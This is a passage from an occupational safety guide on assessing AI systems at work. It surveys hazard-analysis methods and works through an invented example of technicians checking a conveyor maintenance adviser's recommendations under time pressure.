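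Testing matters because a risk control changes the job. If withholding the label slows inspections, for example, the assessor has to return to step 4 and look for new ways the work could fail.

### Who should take part

An assessment will be inaccurate if it leaves out the workers. The buyer and the manager know the contract and the required procedure, but the inspectors who do the work know which step they skip when the queue grows.

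One person working alone is unlikely to identify enough of the risks. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied people using Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a network of connected tasks. Individual participants' analyses had poor validity, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled them. Experts also reviewed the "false alarms", which were risks that participants had named but the researchers had not counted as correct, and concluded that they might be credible.

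If five people each notice 40 per cent of the risks, independently of one another, together they will find about 92 per cent. Five inspectors from the same shift would find fewer because they would notice many of the same things, so the depot would do better to ask an inspector, a member of the crane crew, the storekeeper, a night worker and the technician. The role table shows whom to invite. Each person should list the risks alone before the group meets, because people may otherwise just agree with the most senior person in the room. Whoever chose the system should contribute to the assessment but not lead it.

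Taking part in the assessment also affects whether people accept the result. Inspectors who helped design a check have more reason to do it properly, and people are unlikely to describe a shortcut to an assessor they distrust. Workers' representatives can report what several people are afraid to say under their own names, and many employers are legally required to consult them.

Representatives need some preparation. Logeais (2026), in *IA en entreprise*, warns that those who don't understand a system may approve it for lack of technical arguments and discover the consequences six months later. Logeais writes for a training provider, which has an interest in saying so. But preparation can be cheap. An hour with the sling system and a pile of slings in known condition would teach a representative a lot about the system's mistakes.

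### Hierarchical task analysis

Several established methods can help with steps 3 and 4. The simplest is hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s. The analyst breaks a goal into smaller tasks and writes a "plan" for each level, giving the order of the tasks and the conditions for doing them. The analyst can stop dividing a task once the probability of failure, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is small enough to ignore.

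An analysis of the second depot might begin like this:

- 0. Decide whether the sling is safe to use
  - Plan 0: do 1 to 4 in order. If more than five slings are waiting, skip 3.
  - 1. Check the sling's tag
  - 2. Photograph the sling and read the label
  - 3. Feel along both sides of the fabric
  - 4. Settle the result
    - Plan 4: if the sling is damaged but the label is "fit", do 4.1 and then 4.2. Otherwise do only 4.2.
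    - 4.1. Find a supervisor and get a signature
    - 4.2. Enter the decision

After watching a busy hour, the assessor added the line about skipping task 3, which the depot's procedure doesn't mention. Task analysis shows exactly which step people skip and when, but it explains little about why they skip it or about people who influence the task without doing it, such as the manager who set the pace.

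### STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) includes those people in the analysis. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, developed it in the late 2000s. As *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains, the analyst starts with the events to prevent, then traces control actions and feedback to work out how those events could happen. A control action is something a person or machine does to direct the work, such as setting a target or releasing a sling. Feedback is the information that shows that person or machine what happened next.

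Older techniques mainly look for parts that break. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* notes that STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly. At the second depot, a damaged sling could reach a crane even if the software performed as tested, the inspector kept to the schedule, and the supervisor signed whenever asked.

Analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

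| Problem | Example at the second depot | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | Nobody suspends the system when it starts to miss more damaged slings | Nobody counts the misses |
| Somebody takes it when it is unsafe | The inspector releases a damaged sling labelled "fit" | Reports of failed slings go only to head office |
| It comes too early or too late | The supervisor arrives to sign after the inspector has given up and passed the sling | The supervisor doesn't know how long inspectors wait |
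| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager keeps the forty-second allowance when older, dirtier slings arrive | The manager sees only hourly scores |

The last column often suggests the cheapest remedies. Sending a copy of each failure report to the bench would cost the depot almost nothing.

Assessors can combine STPA with a task analysis. In the dressing robot study, this meant dividing the job of helping someone dress into segments, then looking for unsafe things the user might do in each one.

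### FRAM

An analyst using the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, studies how work usually goes right. The reasoning, given in *Where the rubber meets the road*, is that people constantly adjust how they work because instructions are incomplete and conditions change. These adjustments usually turn out well and look correct in hindsight, but when one turns out badly, people call it an error.

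The analyst lists the activities that produce the result, which FRAM calls functions, and describes each by six aspects. For the function "feel along the sling", these might be:

| Aspect | Entry | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A sling arrives at the bench | Several at once before the cranes start |
| Output | A finding of "damaged" or "sound" | Less certain when the inspector hurries |
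| Precondition | The sling is clean enough to inspect | Muddy after rain |
| Resource | A trained inspector | Sometimes an agency worker |
| Control | The procedure and the hourly score | The score matters more near the end of the month |
| Time | Forty seconds | Less if the previous sling needed a signature |

The analyst then connects functions wherever the output of one affects another, and considers what happens when several of them vary together. For example, on a wet Monday the slings are muddy, an agency worker is covering for an absent inspector, and the cranes start early. Staff at the bench can cope with any one of these, but when all three coincide, they may rely on the label alone. An investigator might then find no broken part or broken rule.

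Health researchers have used FRAM to compare work as imagined with work as done. *Evaluation of cardiovascular fall risk assessment and management in Dutch fall clinics*, for example, compares national guidelines with clinics' daily practice. Researchers can also use FRAM to involve workers in choosing improvements. For *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis*, researchers interviewed clinical, management and administrative staff, built a model of the work, and used a workshop to agree on improvements.

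### SEIPS and KOMPASS

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, published in 2006 by Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is broader and easier to start with. It divides a hospital's work system into people, tasks, tools, organisation and environment, and links these to care processes and to results for patients and staff. Like Alter's nine elements, it works well as a checklist for the first visit to any workplace.

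Researchers at ETH Zurich developed KOMPASS in the 1990s as a method for designing automated work. A team using it examines the whole work system, each person's job, and the division of tasks between people and machines. Its criteria for that division include whether people can follow what the machine is doing, who has the authority to decide, and whether people can vary how closely their work is tied to the machine ("dynamic coupling").

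| Method | Heading | Finding at the second depot |
|---|---|---|
| SEIPS | Environment | The bench lamp leaves the stitching in shadow |
| SEIPS | Organisation | The score rewards speed |
| SEIPS | Results for staff | Inspectors worry about the score at home |
| KOMPASS | Process transparency | Nobody can see which part of the photograph led to the label |
| KOMPASS | Decision authority | A "fit" label stands unless a supervisor signs |
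| KOMPASS | Dynamic coupling | Inspectors can't hide the label or ask for it later |

An assessor doesn't need all of these methods for one bench. A task analysis combined with STPA's four problems will cover most simple jobs. FRAM is worth the extra effort when something goes wrong and nobody can say what was unusual about that day. KOMPASS is most useful before a purchase, while the buyer can still ask for a different division of tasks.

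### How far to trust the methods

In one test of STPA, Net-HARMS and a third method based on systems thinking, researchers measured how consistent analysts were when they repeated an analysis (reliability) and how well their findings matched a reference (validity). STPA produced the longest lists of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. An employer therefore can't assume a hazard is absent just because one analyst didn't list it.

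Comparisons between methods haven't shown that one is clearly best either. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two in which STPA was judged best at covering the most important hazards of autonomous ships. In another, on automatic braking in cars, STPA, FRAM and two older methods all had advantages and disadvantages. Using a method that is better at finding hazards also doesn't guarantee that anyone removes them.

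The assessment mainly requires people's time. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of radiotherapy equipment, lists three possible drawbacks of the method: people are unfamiliar with it, it may take a long time, and it identifies hazards without assessing their risk. A team from outside the department did most of the work, which saved the clinical staff time. The department then had to decide which scenarios mattered, and chose the ones it found interesting, partly because of recent experience with the machine. This is a reasonable way to narrow a long list, but the study acknowledges that the resulting priorities are subjective and don't transfer to other departments.

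FRAM is also conceptually demanding and dependent on the analyst's judgement, according to *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, which describes its use in a veterinary hospital. Deciding whether something is a prerequisite or a resource "can seem somewhat semantic". If an assessor is still unsure after ten minutes how to classify a clean sling, for example, they should pick one and move on.

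These weaknesses strengthen the case for pooling several people's findings. Three people who each spend two hours with a simple method may well find more than one specialist who spends six hours with an elaborate one, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### Tools made for AI

The methods described so far were not designed for AI, so an assessor using them could forget to ask about training data or software updates. Two newer tools deal with this by following an AI system from the first idea onwards.

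*How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), from the Canadian research organisation Institute for Work & Health, identifies seven points in a system's life at which people can act on health and safety. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Point | Advice | At a sling depot |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the purpose | Match the system's pace to what people can do, and design it with workers | Agree the time per sling before asking for prices |
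| Acquiring data | Use data from the actual site, covering all groups of workers | Photograph the depot's own dirty slings |
| Training the system | Have workers and safety professionals look for unsafe or biased outputs | Inspectors mark which errors could drop a load |
| Testing | Try it in situations where safety is at stake | Show it cut slings in poor light |
| Deployment | Explain the system, train staff, assess risks and choose controls | Tell inspectors what kinds of damage it misses |
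| Monitoring | Watch for falling performance, and check whether AI contributed to incidents | Look up the label of every sling that fails |
| Retirement | Prepare people for whatever comes next, keep records and protect data | Let inspectors practise without labels before the contract ends |

An employer that buys a finished product has little control over its data and training, but can use those two rows to question the vendor. Retirement is easy to overlook, and it matters most where inspectors have relied on the labels for years.

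The institute also recommends sharing responsibility, for example through an AI committee. A committee can include people who would otherwise hear about the system too late, but at least one member still needs an explicit duty to act.

*Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) sets out the framework behind this advice. Bierbrier and Jetha drew the framework from existing literature and practical resources, and the institute calls it preliminary. Bierbrier says that recommendations for specific kinds of AI are still needed. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it does not include a trial showing that workplaces that followed it did better.

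The second tool is an Australian scorecard from *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2022). The researchers combined Australia's AI ethics principles with Safe Work Australia's principles of good work design, and arranged the resulting risks by the stages of the "AI Canvas", a business planning tool that covers, among other things, what a system should predict, the consequences of its errors and the data it needs. They consulted AI experts, safety professionals, regulators, policymakers and organisations adopting AI while developing the scorecard.

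There was good reason to think employers needed prompting. In a McKinsey survey, 62 per cent of businesses recognised cybersecurity as a risk of AI, but only 19 per cent recognised physical safety as one, and only 15 per cent were doing anything about physical safety.

Each row of the scorecard links an ethical risk to an example and to a hazard that safety practitioners already know. These rows are shortened:

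| Stage | Example of harm | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A manager ignores staff who say a toy is about to sell out, because the software predicts enough stock | Low job control |
| Judgement | A security worker spends most of the day dismissing false alarms | Work demands |
| Outcome | The personnel department won't discuss a question because answering it is the chatbot's job | Poor relationships |
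| Input | Workers refuse to let the system use their injury records, fearing it will count against them | Poorly managed change |

The last example conflicts with the Canadian institute's advice to include injury records and worker characteristics in the training data. Such records could make a safety system more accurate, but workers may stop reporting injuries if they expect the records to affect their job prospects. An employer that wants the data should first agree with representatives on who can see it and which uses to prohibit.

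The user then rates the consequence and likelihood of each risk. In the published example, a plant stops training new employees to use protective equipment after six months without incidents, and the consequence is rated "insignificant". *AI WHS Scorecard* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2021) states that all the ratings are for demonstration only, so employers should not copy them. The consultations suggest that the questions make sense to practitioners, but they can't show that two assessors would give the same ratings. An assessor can also complete the whole scorecard at a desk, in which case it will describe work as imagined rather than work as done.

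The 14 categories of hazard that Schulte and colleagues compiled are useful for checking a finished assessment for omissions. Some are hazards an assessor on site might overlook, such as cyberattacks on equipment and the hidden, poorly paid work of preparing data for AI. Schulte and colleagues found 120 sources on job loss and only 27 on physical trauma, but they warn that these numbers reflect how much people have written about each hazard, not how serious it is.

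### When to review the assessment

Many employers review risk assessments once a year. In September 2026, Anact argued that this is no longer enough for AI. According to Pratiques en santé's *IA et santé au travail* (2026), Anact thinks the usual categories of psychosocial risk still apply, but that periodic diagnosis covers past conditions while updates, data and uses keep changing. Anact calls for "prospective and continuous" prevention that focuses on how work is organised.

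The argument is convincing for software that a vendor can change overnight. Cebulla and colleagues give another reason not to wait: the effects of a new technology are hardest to foresee early on, when changes are cheap, and may become clear only once changes are expensive. *Preparing to work with artificial intelligence* (Cebulla, Szpak and Knight, 2023) adds that risks can persist or return during a system's life.

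The system can also change people's jobs after it is installed, and an assessment made in the week of installation would miss those changes. INRS, France's research institute for occupational safety, describes a French study that surveyed 250 decision-makers, followed ten uses of AI over time and observed work at six sites. Because the systems kept learning, workers became responsible for maintaining and supervising them as well as using them, and this extra work lacked recognition.

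Continuous assessment shouldn't involve constant surveillance of workers. Pratiques en santé reports a warning from INRS that such surveillance can create psychosocial risks and shift responsibility onto the employee. Employers can instead agree in advance which events will reopen the assessment.

| Trigger | How the second depot could notice it |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the software or changes the threshold | The contract requires notice, and somebody runs the same 50 test photographs every month |
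| The manager changes the pace, score, staffing or signature rule | The manager must tell the assessor before the change |
| Different people or different slings arrive | The agency or the storekeeper reports it |
| A sling fails, a load drops or somebody gets hurt | The investigator looks up the label and that day's targets |
| Inspection times or overrides change sharply | The overseer reads the monthly log for the whole group |
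| A worker or representative asks for a review | The safety meeting has a standing item for it |
| A year passes without any of these | Somebody puts the date in the calendar |

Rerunning the test photographs is an easy way to detect unannounced updates. If the software normally gives the same photograph the same label, even one different label shows that something has changed. The depot can then ask the vendor what happened and repeat the test with planted slings.

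A review need not repeat the whole assessment. If the pace of work increases, assessors should again compare the time needed with the time allowed, but a change of vendor affects nearly every part of the assessment. The yearly review is meant to catch gradual changes that would not otherwise prompt one, such as inspectors no longer feeling along the fabric.

### A version for small firms

A firm with eight employees is unlikely to draw control loops or describe functions by six aspects. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* points out that small and medium-sized firms may lack resources and specialist expertise, and that the quality of risk assessments varies substantially between sectors and organisations. If such a firm has to produce a full analysis, it may copy one from the internet.

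Two people can do a minimal version of the assessment in about half a day. At least one of them should be someone who already uses the system in their own work.

1. Spend half an hour writing down which jobs and tasks the system affects, and how often. Logeais (2026), in *Introduction de l'IA*, recommends that worker representatives put this question to the employer first. An employer who can't answer has often not decided, which is useful to know before the system arrives.
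2. Spend an hour watching people use 20 outputs at a busy time. Record how long each check takes and what the person looks at.
3. Spend an hour asking three people, separately, what the worst mistake the system could make is, who would notice it, and what that person could do about it.
4. Spend half an hour choosing a change. Start at the top of the hierarchy of risk controls and stop at the first measure the firm can afford.
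5. Watch the job again for half an hour a month later, and write down what will trigger the next review.

This would probably reveal the second depot's worst problems, which are the forty-second allowance, the signature rule and the hourly score. No one needs any knowledge of AI to find or fix them.

The minimal version misses rare errors. The sling system wrongly passes one damaged sling in every 1,000 it inspects, so somebody watching 20 inspections has a 2 per cent chance of being there when it happens. Half a day is also too short to detect slow changes such as sore wrists or fading skills, and it may not include the night shift. In a firm of eight, the owner can easily guess who complained about the pace, so a representative from outside the firm or a trade association may hear things that the owner won't.

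A small firm needs to do more than this if a wrong output could kill somebody, but it can choose which methods to pay for. A small sling depot, for example, could skip the diagrams and pay for a day's help with a test that mixes damaged slings in with sound ones, to see whether its inspectors catch the damage that the software misses.

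## A worked assessment of a maintenance adviser

The distribution centre in this example and all its figures are invented. Its 20 conveyors carry boxes past pickers, who stand beside the belts and take out goods for customers' orders. Sensors on each conveyor record vibration, temperature and motor current. An AI system, the adviser, uses these readings to recommend that a maintenance technician run, slow or stop a conveyor. Head office judges the shift manager on uptime, the share of time the conveyors run at full speed.

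The assessor watches a busy shift and a night shift, maps the tasks and interviews people separately.

### Who does what

| Role | Holder | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Technician, one per shift | Gets each recommendation with a one-line reason |
| Affected workers | Thirty pickers | Never see the recommendations, but hear the belts all shift |
| Overseer | Nobody | Nobody counts wrong recommendations |
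| Manager who sets targets | Shift manager | Loses uptime whenever a belt slows or stops |
| Maintainer | Vendor's engineer | Recalibrates the sensors twice a year |
| Buyer | Head office | Wanted fewer breakdowns |
| Vendor | Software firm | Tested the adviser on newer conveyors |

The adviser gathers and analyses information and suggests an action, but it can't move a belt, so formally the technician makes every decision. The technician has plenty of job control over repairs but very little over the checks, because the screen sets their order and pace. The pickers have to work at the pace of the belt.

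The technician may slow any conveyor but needs the shift manager's agreement to stop one for more than five minutes. The manager usually asks whether the stop can wait until the break. The technician's job description includes "verifying all recommendations", so if a picker is injured because of a bad one, the technician will probably be blamed.

Pickers used to call the technician over when a roller sounded wrong. Several tell the assessor that they have stopped because they assume the sensors have detected the problem. A stopped belt also lowers their hourly count, so they don't always like a careful technician.

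### How much the technician can check

A shift has 420 working minutes. Other duties take 210, which leaves 210 minutes for 140 recommendations, or 90 seconds each. For a proper check, the technician walks to the conveyor, looks, listens and compares these observations with the sensor readings. The assessor times a careful technician doing this on a quiet night, and it takes four minutes. Checking all 140 recommendations would take 560 minutes, so the time-pressure ratio is 560/210, or about 2.7. The technician has time to check only about 52 of them properly.

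Two engineers from another site compare 400 old recommendations with the repair records and find that 20, or 5 per cent, were wrong. At that rate, a shift has 7 wrong recommendations. The assessor assumes that a proper check finds 80 per cent of errors. This is plausible because *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that complex inspection tasks typically have error rates of 20 to 30 per cent.

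If the technician checks recommendations in the order they arrive until time runs out, the sum is:

- 52 of 140 recommendations get a check, and these include about 2.6 of the 7 errors.
- The technician finds 80 per cent of those, or about 2.
- About 5 errors get through.

In practice, then, the adviser decides the other 88 cases by itself, whatever the job description says.

The technician could instead spend 90 seconds checking each of the 140 recommendations. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. If a four-minute check finds 80 per cent of errors, *k* is about 2.5 minutes, and a 90-second check finds 45 per cent. The technician would then catch about 3 errors instead of 2, because they are more likely to find an error in the first minute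 of a check than in the fourth.

That result holds only if the technician starts finding errors immediately. If the walk to the conveyor takes two minutes, a technician with 90 seconds for the check can only look at the screen. The assessor has watched the walk and rules out the 90-second check.

### Checking only what could hurt somebody

The technicians and the assessor review a week's log and mark the recommendations that could injure somebody if they were wrong. Most are advice to run or restart a conveyor with a suspected fault while people are beside it. There are about 50 in a shift. Fully checking them takes 200 minutes, and the other 90 recommendations go unchecked.

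If errors are spread evenly, 2.5 of the 50 high-consequence recommendations are wrong. The technician catches 2 of these errors and misses 0.5. All 4.5 errors among the other 90 recommendations also go uncaught.

| Errors getting through per shift | Checking in order of arrival | Checking the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Lesser | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Total | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The redesign cuts serious errors by more than two thirds without reducing the total. It is clearly worth having, but about two shifts in five would still have at least one serious error that nobody caught.

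It also doesn't help the technician, who now spends 200 of the 210 minutes on checks. That leaves ten minutes for the other 90 recommendations, and just reading and accepting them at ten seconds each would take 15 minutes.

A schedule this full creates long waits. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a formula for how long a task waits for a human reviewer. Suppose that high-consequence recommendations arrive at random, each check takes exactly four minutes, and the technician always gives half of their attention to checks. The average wait would eventually reach 80 minutes. It would be shorter in a shift that starts with nothing waiting, but even 20 minutes is a long time to leave a possibly faulty conveyor running beside people.

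If the technician can drop other work whenever a high-consequence recommendation arrives, the formula gives an average wait of under two minutes, with the same number of checks. The assessor therefore asks which duties the technician can safely interrupt, since paperwork can be left half done but repairs on a dismantled gearbox may not be.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer trying to minimise total delay would check fewer outputs, and less thoroughly, as the queue grows. The four-minute check is therefore likely to get shorter on the busiest days, even if the technician is conscientious.

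### Changing the assumptions

Nobody at the centre knows whether the adviser's errors are spread evenly. It may do worst on unusual faults, which could also be the most dangerous ones, so the assessor repeats the calculation with different assumptions. In each cell, the first figure is for checking in order of arrival and the second is for checking the 50.

| Assumption | Serious errors getting through | All errors getting through |
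|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.8 → 0.5 | 4.9 → 5.0 |
| 5 of the 7 errors are serious | 3.5 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 3.0 |
| 1 of the 7 errors is serious | 0.7 → 0.2 | 4.9 → 6.2 |
| A check finds only half of errors | 2.0 → 1.3 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| A check takes five minutes | 1.9 → 0.8 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| Half of the serious errors end up among the unchecked 90 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 4.9 → 6.0 |

Checking the 50 lets fewer serious errors through in every row. Whether it reduces the total depends on where the errors are.

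The last row is the most worrying. If the adviser itself labels recommendations as high-consequence, a misread sensor could make both the advice and the label wrong. The centre should therefore label recommendations using facts that don't depend on the adviser's diagnosis, such as whether people are beside the conveyor and whether it is restarting after a jam.

The assumption that a check always finds 80 per cent of errors is also optimistic, because wrong recommendations are rare and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite visual search experiments in which people missed about 10 per cent of targets when these were common and 30 to 40 per cent or more when they were rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports one condition in which targets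 were present in 10 per cent of cases and people missed more than half of them. These people were searching images, whereas a technician walks about and can touch and hear the machine, so the figures may not transfer. But they make it reasonable to plan for the 50 per cent row.

Vigilance also falls over time. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. Other work breaks up the technician's 200 minutes, which should help, but the technician may find much less than 80 per cent during a run of checks late in a night shift.

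One remedy is to plant some wrong recommendations. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra screens that contained one and pointed it out afterwards. In another experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that the researchers had planted more often. The centre would therefore have to plant several kinds of wrong recommendation, because a technician who has learned to look for overheating motors may still miss a cracked roller.

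### Comparing further risk controls

The assessor now compares what the centre could add to the redesign. The figures keep the original assumptions.

| Addition | Serious errors getting through | Minutes spent on full checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 200 | Relies on one busy person |
| Remove the adviser | None from the adviser | 0, but more inspection rounds | Faults that the adviser would have found |
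| Guards | 0.5, but fewer can injure anyone | 200 | Don't stop every falling box |
| Automatic slow-down until checked | 0.5, with less exposure during the wait | 200 | Costs uptime |
| Second technician rechecks the 50 | 0.1, if the two miss different things | 200 each | They may miss the same things |
| Merge repeated recommendations | About 0.4 | 140 | Removes a second chance to notice an error |
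| Exempt safety stops from the uptime target | 0.5 instead of 1.0 | 200 | Head office must agree |

Removing the adviser comes first in the hierarchy of risk controls. Doing so would end its errors, but breakdowns might increase. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says that machine-learning monitoring cut unplanned equipment downtime in Amazon's fulfilment centres by 69 per cent. AWS was promoting its own product, but even a much smaller reduction would matter for safety, because people may be tempted to reach into a jammed conveyor.

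The centre should also consider a simpler tool. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested language models that received a specialised program's diagnosis along with data from a simulated chemical plant. The models were right 77 per cent of the time with the diagnosis and 65 per cent without it, but the program alone was right 83 per cent of the time. The models' main fault was failing to use the program's diagnosis when it could have corrected their own. If the centre's adviser is a language model on top of a vibration monitor, the assessor should ask the vendor how well the monitor performs by itself.

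Guards matter even if all the adviser's recommendations are right. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Guarding of conveyors*, which predates the country's current safety law, attributes most serious conveyor accidents to inadequate guarding. Washington State L&I's *Food Manufacturing Conveyors* (2021) describes a labourer who reached for a piece of corn in an unguarded roller, which broke two bones in his forearm. Nothing in the account suggests that the conveyor was faulty, so an adviser that checked only for faults would probably have recommended running it.

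The checks can be dangerous. Washington State L&I also describes a night-shift maintenance worker who heard a roller making an odd noise and leaned against the frame to listen. His arm slipped and the roller dragged it in. Nobody heard him for 10 to 15 minutes, and the people who came didn't know how to stop the belt. A technician who makes 50 checks a shift gets close to moving rollers each time. The centre needs listening points outside the guards, emergency stops within reach, and pickers who know where the stops are.

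Guards also need inspection. WorkSafe Victoria's *Employee's arm severed during conveyor operation* warns of modified guards that still let people reach dangerous parts.

With an automatic slow-down, a conveyor drops to half speed when the adviser makes a high-consequence recommendation about it, and stays there until the technician has checked the recommendation. This is better than slowing down only when the adviser is unsure, because the adviser may be confidently wrong. If the wait for a check is two minutes and the check takes four, 50 slow-downs add up to 300 minutes at half speed, equivalent to 150 minutes of lost running time. The 20 conveyors run for 8,400 minutes in total, so the centre loses less than 2 per cent of its capacity. If waits reached 80 minutes, it would lose a quarter. The centre also needs the guards, because a slow belt can still trap a hand.

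More staff would help, but fully checking all 140 recommendations would take the checking time of nearly three technicians. A second technician could instead recheck the same 50, but Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether having two people search reduces the tendency to miss rare targets.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, also warns that hiring only delays overload if the load keeps growing. With growth of 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito is writing about fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit more work. A distribution centre chooses how many sensors to install, so it can avoid this problem by working out how many extra checks new sensors would create before buying them.

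Sending fewer recommendations would relieve the technician most directly. The adviser now sends one every three minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, that recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. At that limit, the adviser would send 42 recommendations in a shift, which the technician could fully check in 168 minutes. The limit is demanding but realistic, since about a third of the 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) met it.

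But the centre can't safely silence two thirds of the messages. If the adviser stopped sending "run" recommendations, it would still sometimes miss a dangerous fault, and the technician would have nothing to check. It is safer to start by merging repeats. In the log, 15 of the 50 high-consequence recommendations repeat an earlier one about the same fault. Merging them leaves 35, which take 140 minutes.

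Changing the uptime target costs the least. The calculations so far assume that the centre corrects every error the technician catches. If the manager talks the technician out of one stop in four, only 1.5 of the 2 serious errors caught get corrected, and the number that get through doubles from 0.5 to 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career under a throughput metric, as part of its principles for human oversight. Here, that has to apply to the manager as well as the technician, because lost uptime counts against the manager.

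The assessor recommends the guards, the slow-down, merging repeats and the new uptime rule. Each shift, the technician would also check one planted error and five of the lesser recommendations, which brings the total to 41 checks with the 35 high-consequence ones. These would take 164 minutes, and accepting the remaining lesser recommendations would take another 15 minutes, leaving about half an hour spare. The load is lower, but a serious error would still get through in about one shift in three, so the guards come first.

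### The finished record

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and scope | Conveyor adviser, from sensor reading to the pickers beside the belt |
| Took part | Safety adviser, day and night technicians, two pickers, shift manager, vendor's engineer |
| Worst credible harm | A roller crushes an arm; a failing belt throws boxes onto a picker |
| Machine autonomy | Recommends only, but in practice decides whatever nobody checks |
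| Job control | Technician: high for repairs, low for checks. Pickers: low |
| Pace | 560 minutes of checks needed, 210 available |
| Power to challenge | Technician can now stop any conveyor without asking; safety stops don't count against uptime |
| Responsibility | Technician: the 35 high-consequence checks. Shift manager: time to do them. Maintenance manager: overseeing the adviser |
| Relationships | Pickers report odd noises directly to the technician again, and safety stops don't lower their hourly count |
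| Health | Technician's stress and missed breaks; pickers rushing after a stop |
| Risk controls, in order | 1. Interlocked guards, outside listening points and emergency stops. 2. Half speed until checked. 3. Merged repeats. 4. New uptime rule |
| Remaining risk | About one serious wrong recommendation gets through every three shifts |
| Least certain | Whether errors are spread evenly; whether checks really find 80 per cent |
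| Trial | Two conveyors for a month, then the rest |

The centre reviews the assessment after the usual triggers, such as a software update or a request from a workers' representative, and also chooses measurements that would reopen it. It runs three shifts a day, so it can collect 20 planted errors and 100 sampled recommendations in about a week.

| Measurement | Expected | Reopen the assessment if |
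|---|---|---|
| Average time for a proper check | 4 minutes | It exceeds 4 minutes 45 seconds, when the checks no longer fit into the shift |
| High-consequence recommendations per shift | 35 | There are regularly more than 42 |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 | Technicians catch 12 or fewer |
| Errors found in sampled lesser recommendations | 4 in 100 | Technicians find 10 or more |
| Average wait before a high-consequence check | Under 2 minutes | It exceeds 5 minutes |
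| Safety stops that a manager prevents or cuts short | None | There is one |
| Injuries, near misses, and guards that somebody has removed or altered | None | There is one |
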